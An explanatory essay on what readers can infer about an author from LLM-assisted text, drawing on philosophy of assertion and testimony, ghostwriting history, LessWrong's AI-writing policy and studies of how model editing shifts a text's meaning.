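# Writing with Language Models: Whose Ideas a Text Carries and What Readers Can Infer About Its Author

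## What do readers learn from a text beyond what it says?

A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes and rewrites prose on request. LLMs have become ordinary writing tools since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center essay by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), reports that about half of American adults now use chatbots and 24% use them daily. A text is LLM-assisted if a person publishes it under their own name and a model contributed any of the wording, from a single correction to a whole draft. Readers have long used writing to judge the writer as well as the subject, and LLM assistance makes some of those judgements less reliable.

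Suppose a colleague posts a polished 400-word analysis on a shared channel at work, arguing that the company should move its customer records to a new supplier. The analysis gives the prices, the timetable and the main risks. A reader may also want to know whether the colleague believes the recommendation, whether she understands it well enough to answer questions, whether she cares enough about the subject that it would make sense to put her on the project, and whether she is good at this sort of analysis.

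A writer can easily have one of belief, understanding, interest or skill without another. A lawyer can understand an argument she doesn't believe, and a hired copywriter can write skilfully about boilers without being interested in them. Readers also need different evidence to infer each of these qualities.

### What supports each inference

Of the things readers infer about the author, her belief in what she says has the most explicit support, because the post consists largely of assertions. To assert something is to present it as true and accept responsibility for it. Marsili, in *The definition of assertion* (2024), splits that responsibility into two parts. The speaker is open to criticism if the claim is false, and she must answer anyone who fairly challenges it by giving reasons, pointing to the person she relied on, or taking the claim back. A guess carries less responsibility. Someone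 who guesses that Luca kissed Mara can shrug off the question "Is that true?", but someone who flatly states it can't. False assertions also damage a person's reputation as an informant, and Marsili argues that consequences like this do much to keep people from making them. So a reader can usually infer that the author believes what she posted.

Testimony is a person's assertions treated by others as evidence, because that person stands behind them. Philosophers disagree about when a hearer is entitled to rely on it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the main camps. Reductionists require positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, such as a friend's good record as a sports reporter. Non-reductionists allow a hearer to believe what people tell her unless something counts against it. Help from a model makes trouble on either view.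 If the model supplied the claims, the colleague's good record is partly a record of the wrong source, and a reader who trusts by default has to decide whether signs of machine drafting count against the post. (Some philosophers deny that text drafted by a model is the author's testimony at all.)

A person can also vouch for a text she did not write, which means checking it and then taking responsibility for it, as a manager does when she reads and signs her team's report. If she signs the report without reading it, readers can still hold her responsible, but they have very little evidence of what she thinks.

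Understanding is harder to infer from a post, since hardly anyone asserts "I understand this". Readers judge it from how the author handles the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives an example of implicature, which is what a speaker conveys without saying it. Asked where John spends the summer, someone replies "Somewhere in Canada", and the hearer concludes that she doesn't know where in Canada. The hearer can conclude this only because the speaker chose that level of detail herself and would have named the place if she could. Similarly, a well-placed caveat in the colleague's analysis used to suggest that she had seen the problem, but it suggests much less if a model put it there.

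The ability to explain and defend an argument afterwards is more direct evidence of understanding than good prose is. In *Who Owns the Argument?*, Grawitch describes students who hand in polished, coherent work and then cannot explain, defend or revise its argument. This is a teacher's observation, without a count of such students, but it shows that a student can hand in good prose with little grasp of the subject.

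Readers have used the effort behind a text to judge its author's interest and skill. Effort can serve as a costly signal, an act that reveals a hidden quality because it is harder for people who lack that quality. Four hundred careful words about customer records might once have taken an evening, and the work would have been harder for someone bored by the subject. Economists have formal models of what happens when such a signal becomes easier to send, but readers react to the change without any theory. In February 2023, after a fatal shooting at Michigan State University, Vanderbilt University sent its students an email that disclosed in tiny type that it was "paraphrased from OpenAI's ChatGPT". Emily Hodgson Anderson recounts the protests and the university's apology in *If using ChatGPT is cheating, what about ghostwriting?* (2026). The senior she quotes did not object to the email's plea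 for people to look after one another, but complained that the administrators couldn't be bothered to reflect on it themselves.

Anderson also tells of a late nineteenth-century sculptor who went to court to rebut a claim that his assistant had made the works he took credit for. The judge made him sculpt a bust on the spot, since the finished works could not show who had made them. A reader of the analysis can similarly ask the colleague to take questions in a meeting. Her answers would show fairly well whether she understands it, though they would show very little about her writing. Taking questions would be evidence of her interest only if she could have stayed away.

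### Wording and ideas

Whether any of this matters for a given post depends on what the author handed over. In 1981, the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished three roles covered by the word "speaker", which O'Driscoll and McGreal (2026) apply to writing with AI in *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship*. The animator physically produces the utterance, the author, in Goffman's sense, composes the words, and the principal is the party whose position the words represent and who answers for them. When a politician delivers a speechwriter's text, the politician is the animator and principal, and the speechwriter is the author. Because everyday English uses "author" for both the composer and the principal, O'Driscoll and McGreal rename the composer the "designer". They would let a model share the designer's work as long as a human remains the principal.

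Grawitch makes nearly the same distinction, but starts with the writer's thinking. Someone who offloads "translation" already has the claims and judgements and wants help putting them into prose. Someone who offloads "substance" leaves the argument, its supporting reasons and its conclusion to the model. If the colleague handed over only the wording, her post is still decent evidence of what she believes and understands, but poor evidence of how well she writes. If she handed over the ideas, a reader needs other evidence for all four inferences, except for whatever she took on by vouching for the result.

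Changing a text's wording can also change its ideas. O'Driscoll and McGreal concede that writing down what you think you want to say helps you find out what you really want to say, and Grawitch likewise holds that putting ideas into language exposes gaps in them. *Wordsmiths and the Business of Rhetoric*, a linguist's study of speechwriters that predates language models, quotes the presidential scholar Medhurst on how this happens in speeches. A new term in the second draft becomes a new verb form in the third, then a rearrangement of sentences, then part of a new paragraph, which calls for a new illustration, until the final draft may have lost the original sentiment altogether. This can happen without anyone intending to change the policy. The claim that a language model "only helped with the wording" is therefore safe if the model made a few corrections, but doubtful if it rewrote the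 text thoroughly.

### Ghostwriters, speechwriters, editors and translators

People put their names to words others had written long before software could write for them. The Athenian speechwriter Lysias won admiration for how lifelike he made his clients sound. Warren Harding became, by Medhurst's account, the first modern president with a speechwriter on staff when he hired Judson Welliver as "literary executive secretary to the president". Ted Sorensen is supposed to have answered "Ask not" when somebody asked whether he had written John F. Kennedy's line "ask not what your country can do for you".

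The joke works because the audience knows that presidents have speechwriters. Robert Schlesinger, a historian of White House speechwriting whom *Wordsmiths and the Business of Rhetoric* quotes at length, distinguishes the authorship of a speech from its ownership. He cares about how carefully a president adopts the words and how well they express that president's philosophy and policies, since the president will have to answer for them. Listeners to a presidential address can therefore infer much about the administration's position but little about how the president writes. An interpreter's role is even clearer, because the words she speaks commit someone else. Readers of a translated novel know that the translator chose the English words, and readers of most published books can assume that an editor worked on the text.

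With ghostwritten books, it is less clear that readers know who did the writing. Anderson notes that the ghostwriter is usually credited indirectly, perhaps as a friend or consultant in the acknowledgements, and only sometimes named on the cover. A ghostwriter who writes for Inside Higher Ed says that clients supply the expertise and many edit the draft, but still sums up the outcome as "My words, their name." Readers can resent ghostwriting when they notice it, as some did with the actor Millie Bobby Brown's 2023 novel. Clients sometimes blame the ghostwriter for what a book says, as Kristi Noem, the former US Secretary of Homeland Security, did over a passage in her memoir about meeting Kim Jong Un.

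Anderson's conclusion that readers still want the words to come from the mind of the person on the byline is probably too general. For *It was 80% me, 20% AI*, Hwang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 19 professional writers compose short passages with help from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and surveyed 30 avid readers about the results. The readers were less worried than the writers, and curious about what the AI had contributed. The responses of 30 enthusiasts to creative writing don't show how people would react to a condolence email or a colleague's recommendation, but they suggest that the preference for the named author's own words varies with the kind of text. Hwang and colleagues also note that people call a work "authentic" either because it traces back to a particular source or because it matches its creator's views and values. A good ghostwritten speech can be authentic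 in the second sense even though someone other than the speaker wrote it.

A ghostwritten speech can still suggest what its speaker knows, because speechwriters treat access to the speaker as essential. Alan Perlman, who wrote for executives at General Motors and Kraft, studied how each client spoke and preferred to make a point, and what they knew of the world, so that a speech would contain only what that speaker could believably know. A model given a one-line prompt has none of this information, and it may well produce an argument that its user could not have made.

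Ghostwriters were also expensive. Anderson reports that high-end ones charge fees in the mid-six figures, so anyone reading a colleague's 400 words could assume, without thinking about it, that she hadn't hired one. Cheap language models have removed the basis for that assumption.

### A ladder of AI help

Readers learn little from "She used AI" because the phrase covers so many ways of working with a model. The ladder below sorts the common ones roughly by how much of the thinking the person does.

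| Kind of help | What the person supplies | What the model supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | The whole text | Corrections to spelling, grammar and punctuation |
| Light editing | The whole text | Changes to scattered words or sentences |
| Cleaning up dictation | The ideas, spoken aloud, and most of the words | Sentence breaks, order, cuts to repetition |
| Rewriting a full draft | A complete argument in prose | New wording throughout, sometimes a new emphasis |
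| Expanding bullet points | The main claims | The links between them, many of the reasons and examples, nearly all the prose |
| Generating from a one-line prompt | A topic, perhaps a conclusion | The argument and the wording |

Few people mind proofreading. In a 2023 interview for Scientific American's *What Humans Lose When AI Writes for Us*, the linguist Naomi Baron said that people already took spell-check, autocomplete and translation programs for granted. Heavy editing, which rewrites several sentences in a row or adds new ones, really starts when the model rewrites a full draft. A one-line prompt produces fully generated text, in which all the wording comes from the model, whatever instructions the person gave.

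The share of words a model changed does not show whether it changed only the phrasing or also the ideas. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) had three open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 edit 1,000 human-written documents. Their 31 prompts covered eight types of edit, from fixing grammar to "adding detail", and they measured each result by the share of words changed. That share can be the same for a text that gained only smoother phrasing and one that gained a new reason for its conclusion. *MixDetect* (2026), which presents software for locating AI edits word by word, calculates the overall amount of editing by multiplying its scope by its intensity. A text with one half completely rewritten can therefore score the same as one altered moderately throughout.

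Editing by a language model changes word use in a different way from full generation, not just to a lesser degree. Shan and her co-authors found that fully generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human writing and used words more evenly (a property they measure as entropy). Edited text had only a slightly more varied vocabulary than its own human source, and its entropy was lower.

The author's work after the model has finished also matters. Grawitch argues that a person can regain ownership of an argument by questioning its assumptions, working out its implications and revising it. Someone who gives a model one line and then spends two hours checking and cutting the draft may understand the final text better than someone who has a model expand her own bullet points and posts the result unread, but readers see only the final text.

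### How much of the web is machine-written

Bestvater and colleagues drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 snapshots of the web, taken between January 2021 and July 2026 by the nonprofit archive Common Crawl. They ran the text through Open Pangram, a detector that estimates whether a model wrote a text. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship or editing. The share was 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Across the 2026 samples, the share was about 10% on .com sites, 4.6% on .org sites and around 1% on .edu and .gov sites.

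The 35% figure is uncertain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date that software can read, and those pages are not a random selection. Pew Research Center also warns in its methodology that the archive under-represents sites behind a login or a paywall, which hold much of the writing between colleagues. The detector scores each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully generated), and the researchers counted every page at 0.2 or above, so the 10% includes both substantially edited pages and fully generated ones. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT existed, and most of those were presumably false alarms.

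*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer estimate that is more than twice as high, with AI-generated or AI-edited text on about 24% of pages in August 2026. Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages, combined two detectors, and corrected for both false alarms and missed cases. Pew's restriction to English cannot explain the gap, since they found more such text in English than in other languages. The correction for missed cases probably explains part of it, and the exclusion of pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text may explain some too. They also sorted sites by how well the rest of the web links to them. The share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites, mostly big platforms and institutions, and 27.5% on the least connected, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal sites.

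## Is text drafted by a model the named author's testimony?

TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, argues that it is not. The essay appeared on LessWrong, an online forum for long posts about reasoning and AI, and the forum's moderators later drew on it for their rule about AI-written posts. TsviBT works through a great many examples, but the argument has four steps:

1. Readers care about the thinking that produced a text, and how they should take the words depends on that thinking.
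2. Anyone who publicly states something as true stakes some reputation on it and has to be open to questions about it.
3. As of 2025, text from a model has no thinker behind it who could do either.
4. So people shouldn't share such text as if someone had written it, and readers are unwise to read it as if someone had.

Staking one's reputation and being open to questions correspond to the two parts of responsibility that Marsili finds in assertion. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, associates accounts based on liability with C. S. Peirce and accounts based on the duty to answer challenges with Robert Brandom, and finds Brandom's kind easier to defend. TsviBT wants both kinds of responsibility, and expects readers to track how often an author is right and to cross-examine her.

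People already keep such records by subject, as TsviBT points out, trusting one friend about mathematics and another about handling emotions. An author who answers a correction with "that part was just AI" makes her record misleading, because she would presumably have taken the credit if the claim had held up. Readers also need to know where a claim started. In one of TsviBT's examples, David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve, so David has only one witness when he thinks he has two. The same could happen at work if two colleagues separately recommended a new supplier after getting the recommendation from the same model.

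People who have to act on what strangers send them care a good deal about being able to ask questions. In *I want your own words*, seanmonstar (2026) asks anyone reporting a software bug to write the report themselves. When a model has written the report, the maintainer can't tell whether the sender understood it well enough to answer a question about it.

### Two identical texts

TsviBT borrows a phrase from probability theory to explain why the process behind a text matters: text does not "screen off" thought. Suppose a reader wants to know Q, has a text T, and might also learn H, how the text came about. T screens off H from Q if learning H makes no difference once the reader has T:

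P(Q | T, H) = P(Q | T)

This may not always hold, even though readers see only the text. If two people publish exactly the same words, what each of them was thinking may still matter.

Say that Ana and Ben each post the sentence "Moving the customer records will take about six weeks." Ana asked the engineers who did the last move and added up their estimates. Ben asked a model for a paragraph about the timetable and pasted it in. A reader who knows this should trust Ana's figure more than Ben's and expect Ana to be able to say whether it includes testing. If the move takes fourteen weeks, the reader learns something about Ana's planning, but learns mainly that Ben pastes things in without checking them. Because the sentence is the same in both posts, it can't justify these different conclusions.

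In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host opens another door, reveals a goat, and offers to let the contestant switch to the remaining door. If the host knows where the car is and always reveals a goat, switching wins two times in three. If the host opened one of the other doors at random and happened to reveal a goat, switching wins only half the time. The contestant sees the same thing in both games, so they need to know how the host chose the door to work out the odds.

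Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, calls machine-written texts that nobody can distinguish from human ones "epistemic doppelgängers". TsviBT thinks exact doubles are rare in practice, because an author's choice of words, emphasis and sentence structure shows how she thinks about the subject, and a model's choices replace hers. But the argument doesn't depend on readers noticing the difference. If anything, readers are worse off when they can't detect the substitution, because they will keep drawing the conclusions that Ana's sentence would have justified.

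Readers also rely on there being a thought behind a text when they decide how hard to work at understanding it. A commenter on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) had fed half-written papers to Anthropic's model Claude and sometimes found its reasoning hard to follow. Had a human written a difficult passage, the commenter would have assumed that it made sense and would be worth the effort. The commenter lacked that confidence in Claude's writing, and realised how much deference they had been giving human authors.

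### When the text is enough

Whether a reader needs to know where a text came from depends on what the reader wants to learn from it. In the discussion under TsviBT's essay, one reader imagined two posts. The first is a 2,000-digit number that anyone can easily verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, which claims that a simple procedure leads from every positive whole number to 1. In the second, someone who interviewed Vietnam veterans in nursing homes presents their first-person accounts of human rights abuses. The number would be just as good a counterexample if a model had produced it, but the accounts would be worthless.

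This is a good objection to any claim that model text can never do the job of human text. Some readers of the essay went further, arguing that most communication is about the world, so what counts is how accurate the text is. That seems right for anything a reader can check easily. Even seanmonstar, who dislikes reading machine-written bug reports, feels torn about them, because the bug may be real and fixing it would help everyone. But TsviBT replies that most of what people tell each other is fairly hard to very hard to verify, including expert opinion, personal stories and reports of one's own state of mind.

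In a post that Daily Nous excerpts, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that it matters who wrote a philosophical argument, even though readers can assess the argument, like the Collatz number, without knowing who produced it. Readers have limited time and expertise, so they need some evidence that an argument is worth assessing before they assess it. Expert authorship is such evidence, and Schwitzgebel holds that this would be true even if a model had produced exactly the same text. He calls this "evidence about evidence".

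How much the author's identity matters depends on what other evidence the reader has. Another philosopher, Dale Miller, replied that once a paper has appeared in *Ethics*, a leading journal, it hardly matters whether a human wrote it. A logician answered that publication doesn't come close to making the author's identity uninformative, because published papers vary so much in quality and the author has usually thought about the subject far more than the referees have. Miller agreed about authors he already respects, but was unsure that he would prefer a paper by an unknown human to one by an AI. Matthew Braham asked whether a solution to the Riemann hypothesis would still be worth reading if an AI had found it. The question was hypothetical when he asked it in July 2026, but mathematicians have had a proof found with AI since November, and it is clearly worth reading.

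The colleague's analysis from the previous section has sentences of both kinds. A reader can check the prices against the supplier's quotation, so it doesn't matter who typed them. The analysis also describes the risk of losing records as acceptable. For that, the reader has only the colleague's judgement to rely on, and needs to know whether the assessment is really hers.

### "Someone else produced the text"

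The claim that no thinker stands behind a model's text was the most disputed part of the argument, and it has held up least well. TsviBT wrote that a model won't correct itself, run experiments or gain new information. Commenters pointed out that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, already wrote code, corrected its own mistakes and looked up obscure facts when a task required it. TsviBT answered that models have the mental states needed for grammar or for facts like "Baghdad is the capital of Iraq", but lack the deeper processes that create new concepts. This answer is harder to defend for models that have since helped prove famous conjectures.

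The argument doesn't need this claim. A comment under the essay points out that even if models turn out to have minds, their text is still not *your* testimony. LessWrong's moderators (2026), in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, base their rule on the same idea. They think it is enough that "someone else produced the text", and they compare posting it to plagiarism. People usually object to plagiarism because it steals credit, but the moderators add that it misinforms readers about what the plagiarist believes. For example, a reader might ask why you are so confident of some claim, and you would have to reply that you didn't write that sentence and, on rereading it, aren't all that confident.

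This version is easier to defend because it makes no claim about what goes on inside a model, but it also establishes less. It gives a reason not to pass off a model's text as your own, but no reason to avoid reading text that is labeled as a model's. It also doesn't support TsviBT's complaint that a reader of model text is interacting with nothing, since the "someone else" might be well worth hearing from.

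Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, give another reason to look to the human, which doesn't depend on whether models think. They argue that an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and if the people it deals with can sanction it. Models trained only to continue text fail the first requirement. Models trained further for correctness may meet it, but they fail the second, because assertion is a social practice with norms and nobody can hold a model to them. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, either the person who posts a model's text is answerable for it or nobody is.

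The moderators' reasoning also applies to human ghostwriters. One commenter on TsviBT's essay accepted this and thought that ghostwriting hadn't become a problem before because ghostwriters charge fees. That may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for audiences who know that a speaker uses a speechwriter.

A second moderator supports the LessWrong rule on different grounds. In a comment under the announcement, this moderator says that false "I" statements are not the main problem. People who post a sentence imply that it is interesting and adds something worthwhile to the conversation, whether or not it expresses their own opinion. (The same comment endorses Justis Mills's advice to other users not to let models write for them.)

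This objection applies where the others don't. Suppose the colleague gave a model three bullet points, got back 400 words, and checked that every sentence was true and that she agreed with it. She could answer questions about all of it. But she had picked out only three points as worth a reader's time, and the model added the rest because she had asked for an analysis. In such cases, TsviBT advises sending the prompt instead. That works well for three bullet points but, as one commenter noted, it works badly after a long exchange with a model, because a reader can't reconstruct the result from a single prompt.

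### Choosing and editing

Few people who use a model seriously post its first answer unchanged. Several readers of TsviBT's essay complained that it treats testimony as all or nothing, when most real cases lie between asking for a synonym and asking for an essay on seventeenth-century Spain. But TsviBT does allow for degrees: "The more you change it, the less my objection applies, quantitatively." LessWrong's rule also treats light editing by a model as the author's own writing and requires a label only on heavy editing.

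A more interesting objection is that choosing is a kind of thinking. A commenter listed five ways to arrive at the same sonnet: write it alone, look through a thesaurus, search for nouns beginning with G, splice together dozens of bad computer-generated sonnets, or have a computer generate many and pick one. The commenter thought all five were about equally personal, because in each case a human mind chose that particular sonnet, but TsviBT flatly disagreed.

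The commenter is right that picking a draft shows something about the author, but it may not show much. Choosing the best of eight drafts gives a reader as much information as the answers to three yes-or-no questions. It shows which draft the author liked best as a whole, but it is almost no evidence of whether she would have written a particular sentence. Splicing and rewriting involve many more choices, and more of them concern particular sentences. A reader of a sonnet may care about the author's taste in the whole poem, but a reader of a recommendation about customer records may well want to ask about a particular sentence.

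TsviBT judges intermediate cases by whether the author would have changed the text on finding something wrong, which is a better test than counting changed words. Thinking about a text does nothing to make it truer if the author would leave it alone no matter what. So an author could read a draft, change nothing and still make it better evidence, provided she would have caught any mistakes. Someone who changed a fifth of the words to improve the rhythm might have checked nothing. Readers can't observe what an author would have done, but she could find out by having someone plant a few errors in a draft before she reviews it.

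### Standing by the text

The vouching view is that an author who vouches for every sentence of a text has given readers what they need from testimony, whoever composed the words. This view has plenty of support outside philosophy. In the thread *[Pitch] Narrowed Any*, a moderator of the forum for the programming language Swift expected its policy to allow help from a model as long as people take personal responsibility for the result. In *Authorship Without Writing*, Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) compare people who use a model to senior authors on scientific papers. They note that medical publishers broadly agree that a model can't be an author, but that there is no consensus on whether its user is one.

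Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's model Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. In the discussion under the LessWrong moderators' announcement, he told them that he disliked having to label such text as AI output, and suggested that an author could instead declare that he stands by a piece as fully as if he had written it all himself. He said he would cut anything the model had added that he considered false testimony.

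Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he didn't trust people to judge this correctly, especially as models become more persuasive. He accepted that he uses roughly the same standard himself, standing by the text, but he worried that people think they have met it when they haven't. He said this included a number of the site's most highly rated users, though less often than newcomers. Another moderator told Nanda that the end result is fine if he isn't worried that the model wrote a claim he wouldn't have written and can't defend. So the moderators and Nanda agree on what vouching would achieve, but disagree about how often people who say they vouch for a text really do.

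Habryka was reporting his experience as a moderator and gave no figures, so it is hard to know how common the mistake is. But a case in the same discussion shows that even a careful author can read and approve a text and be badly wrong about it. A commenter was two-thirds of the way through a long series of posts, dictating them and having Claude clean up the transcripts. They had edited the results by hand and hadn't noticed any points being lost or added. On a later reading, the transcripts seemed "basically useless" to them, and they ended up replacing nearly every sentence. They largely excused Claude and blamed their dictation, which hadn't included enough explanation for anyone else to follow.

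Schwitzgebel gives two reasons why checking is so much weaker than writing. First, according to the excerpt in Daily Nous, there is a large difference between producing a sentence and "nodding along while reading something". A reader can easily let an approximate word pass, while a writer starting from nothing has to look for the right one. Second, he doubts that even experts know everything that guides their choice of words, so an expert may approve a phrase she wouldn't have used without noticing that it signals something different to readers. The second reason is harder for the vouching view to answer, because greater care would help with the first, but nobody can check a text against reasons she isn't aware of having.

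How much it matters that a model drafted a text depends on what readers need the named author to vouch for. Daniel Kodsi, who edits The Philosophers' Magazine, thinks it is not very important who first generated a sentence, because the point of writing is to communicate and writers have always relied on editors, dictionaries and stock phrases. Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* replies that academics publish to expose their results to criticism. On this view, a scholar must be both willing to hear criticism and able to respond to it, and she prepares to respond by composing the paragraphs herself. Signing a text is enough to promise that she will answer questions about it, but whether she can keep that promise depends on whether she has done this preparation.

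An author can be completely open about how a text was produced and still not vouch for what it says. David Gunkel published a paper under the title "Prompted by me. Generated by ChatGPT", with a note on how it was produced. Inframethodology's *Why I Refuse to Read the Paper David Gunkel "Co-Authored" with ChatGPT* objects that the note gives up responsibility for the text, so a critic who found a mistake in the paper would have no one to take it up with.

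### Speaking through someone else

Philosophers were writing about how one person can assert something in another's words before chatbots existed. Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* begins with spokespeople. In March 2017, after Donald Trump accused Barack Obama of tapping his phones, Obama's spokesman Kevin Lewis denied that Obama or any White House official under him had ever ordered surveillance of a US citizen. Obama made that denial through Lewis, so if it had been a lie, the lie would have been Obama's, whether or not Lewis believed it.

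According to Ludwig, a spokesperson can commit the principal just as if he had said the words himself, even if he is asleep at the time. The principal must have authorised the spokesperson, and the audience must understand the general arrangement and know that this particular person speaks for the principal.

Lewis was reading out a prepared statement, but spokespeople also answer questions in their own words, and Ludwig compares them to ghostwriters when they do. The principal is then committed to the gist, but can disavow details finer than anything he had in mind when he gave his instructions. He can also endorse those details afterwards. Ludwig says he then stands behind them as if he had specifically intended them, but that this doesn't mean he intended them all along.

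Butlin and Viebahn consider how people might use models to generate proxy assertions on their behalf. Ludwig's account implies that the colleague who has a model draft her analysis, reads it and posts it has authorised the text and endorsed its details, so she is as answerable to readers for it as if she had written it herself. This work therefore supports the vouching view on the question of responsibility.

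It gives much less support to the idea that vouching for a text is as good as writing it. The colleague's endorsement of a finished draft can't make the draft's details evidence of what she thought beforehand. The audience also has to know about the arrangement, and if she told nobody about the model, readers will take every detail as hers. A politician can fairly attribute a clumsy phrase to a spokeswoman, because everyone knew she was choosing the words, but the colleague can't fairly do the same with a model that nobody knew about. The investor Paul Graham, quoted in Willison (2026), says that getting an email signed by a human but written by AI "feels like being lied to".

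Groups are an awkward case for TsviBT because they make assertions that match no one's thinking. Ludwig imagines a chess club that will meet in the library if it is central, free at a convenient time and well equipped. A third of the members think it isn't central, another third think the time is inconvenient, and the rest think the facilities are poor. Each condition therefore wins a two-thirds majority, and the club announces that the library meets all three, which no member believes. Ludwig still counts the announcement as sincere because the members are jointly committed to acting on it. Jennifer Lackey's *Group Assertion* goes further and treats the group itself as the asserter. A company statement that a model drafted and the board approved may not match any one person's thinking, but the same was true of many company statements that people wrote. Readers mostly want to know what the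 company will do, and the board's commitment is enough for that.

### "I was surprised by this result"

Sentences about the author's own experience are the hardest to vouch for. Suppose the colleague ran a trial import of 10,000 customer records into the new supplier's system, and 400 were duplicates. She gives a model her notes and asks for a readable account. The draft includes the sentence "I was surprised by this result." Her notes don't mention surprise. The model added the sentence because such accounts often contain one.

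In the colleague's post, "I" can only mean the colleague, whereas if a spokesman had said the same thing, readers would take "I" to mean the spokesman. Ludwig's example is Marie Harf, a State Department spokeswoman, who said "I think there's a few stages here" about the plan to defeat Islamic State. Nobody would report that the administration had claimed that Harf thought so. A ghostwritten memoir is like the colleague's post. Price recounts in *assisted authorship* that J. R. Moehringer wrote the tennis player Andre Agassi's *Open*, but the "I" in it is Agassi.

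The sentence leads readers to believe that she had expected something else and that the trial changed her mind. They may conclude that the duplicates are a new problem that the old supplier's reports had hidden. They may also ask her what she had expected.

If she had guessed there would be about 100 duplicates and really was surprised, the sentence is true, she can answer the question, and leaving it in does no harm. If she knew from past complaints that the records were full of duplicates, the sentence is false, and she has told her colleagues something untrue about herself, probably without thinking of it as lying. The sentence is harder to judge if she had never formed an expectation, but read the draft, found that 400 does seem like a lot, and let it stand. She can check the number against the import log, but she can check the surprise only against her memory, which the draft may just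 have influenced.

Sentences like this also make honest ones less informative. Suppose, with made-up figures, that people who write "I was surprised" unprompted were surprised 95% of the time, and that authors who leave in a model's version were surprised 40% of the time. If half of all such sentences come from models and readers can't tell which, they should give each one a 67.5% chance of being true, even one that a surprised author wrote herself.

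Earlier drafts can sometimes show whether the named author wrote a claim. In 2025 a LessWrong user called Buck published a post produced with Claude Opus 4.1 and then substantially edited by him. A commenter under TsviBT's essay worried about first-person claims in two passages, including one about having spent a lot of time unsupervised online as a teenager. The published post alone could not show whether Buck had written those passages, but he had also posted his original draft from before the model's involvement, and the commenter found both passages there word for word.

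In the exchange with Nanda under the moderators' announcement, Habryka used "I was surprised by X" as his own example. He said that when a model has written a section containing such phrases, usually no amount of editing will restore it as testimony. That seems too strong for a single sentence, which the colleague can delete, but more plausible for a whole section. A model may have put a dozen small reactions in the section, and an author checking for factual errors would miss most of them. Nanda's promise to cut false testimony depends on noticing it, and a mild report of surprise or unease is easy to miss because it sounds like something anyone might have felt.

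The colleague could also replace the sentence with one that is easier to check. If she wrote down a guess before running the import, she can report the guess and the result so readers can see how far off the guess was.

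## Does the author's meaning survive editing by a model?

A model can change what a text claims by altering only a few words. In this made-up example, the colleague asks a model to tidy three sentences of her analysis:

> The trial import found 400 duplicate records. Support complaints went up the same week. We should not move the billing records until someone has checked them.

The model returns:

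> The trial import created 400 duplicate records. As a result, support complaints went up the same week. We should generally not move the billing records until someone has checked them.

The model has replaced one word and added four. "Found" implies that the duplicates were already in the old records, which counts in the new supplier's favour, while "created" implies that the supplier's system caused them. "As a result" presents two events from the same week as cause and effect. "Generally" turns a firm condition into a rule with exceptions, and a manager in a hurry may decide that this move is an exception. The second version reads a little more smoothly, so the colleague could easily approve it without noticing that its meaning has changed.

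### Essays about money and happiness

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this problem. The researchers first asked 100 Americans to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" They let 55 participants, chosen at random, use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, however they liked. Of these, 28 used it lightly, often for information or advice, and the rest had it write much of the essay.

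A second model then classified each essay's position as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people who had no model. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as everyone else. Light users' essays and ratings were similar to those of people without a model.

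Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the heavy users' essays fail to convey what those users actually think. The experiment can't quite establish this, because participants decided for themselves how much to rely on the model. People with no strong view about money may have been the readiest to let it write. The questionnaire before the task asked about writing habits and attitudes to AI, but not about money, so there is no record of the opinions that the essays might have lost. One heavy user simply told the model to "reach a conclusion", without saying which. (Whether using a model changes the writer's own opinions is a separate question.)

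### Essays written before ChatGPT

For their second study, Abdulhai and colleagues used essays from 2021 in which 86 university students had argued for or against self-driving cars. The students had received comments from an expert and revised their drafts that same year. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, with five instructions that ranged from revising the grammar to expanding the ideas. They could then compare each model's revision with the student's own.

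The students made fairly small changes that moved their essays in different directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays in much the same direction. When given a general instruction to revise, the models used 40% to 60% fewer pronouns and at least 57% more adjectives.

The individual essays show more clearly what happened to the arguments. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked to revise the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, which supports the opposite conclusion. It also deleted "perhaps" and said that America wasn't ready "until we can implement them efficiently". Another student wrote that road tests were "proving" the cars more dangerous than their convenience was worth, and that they would hinder society more than help it. In GPT-5-mini's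 grammar edit, the tests only "suggest" that there "may" be more danger, and the cars are "likely" to be a hindrance "in the near term".

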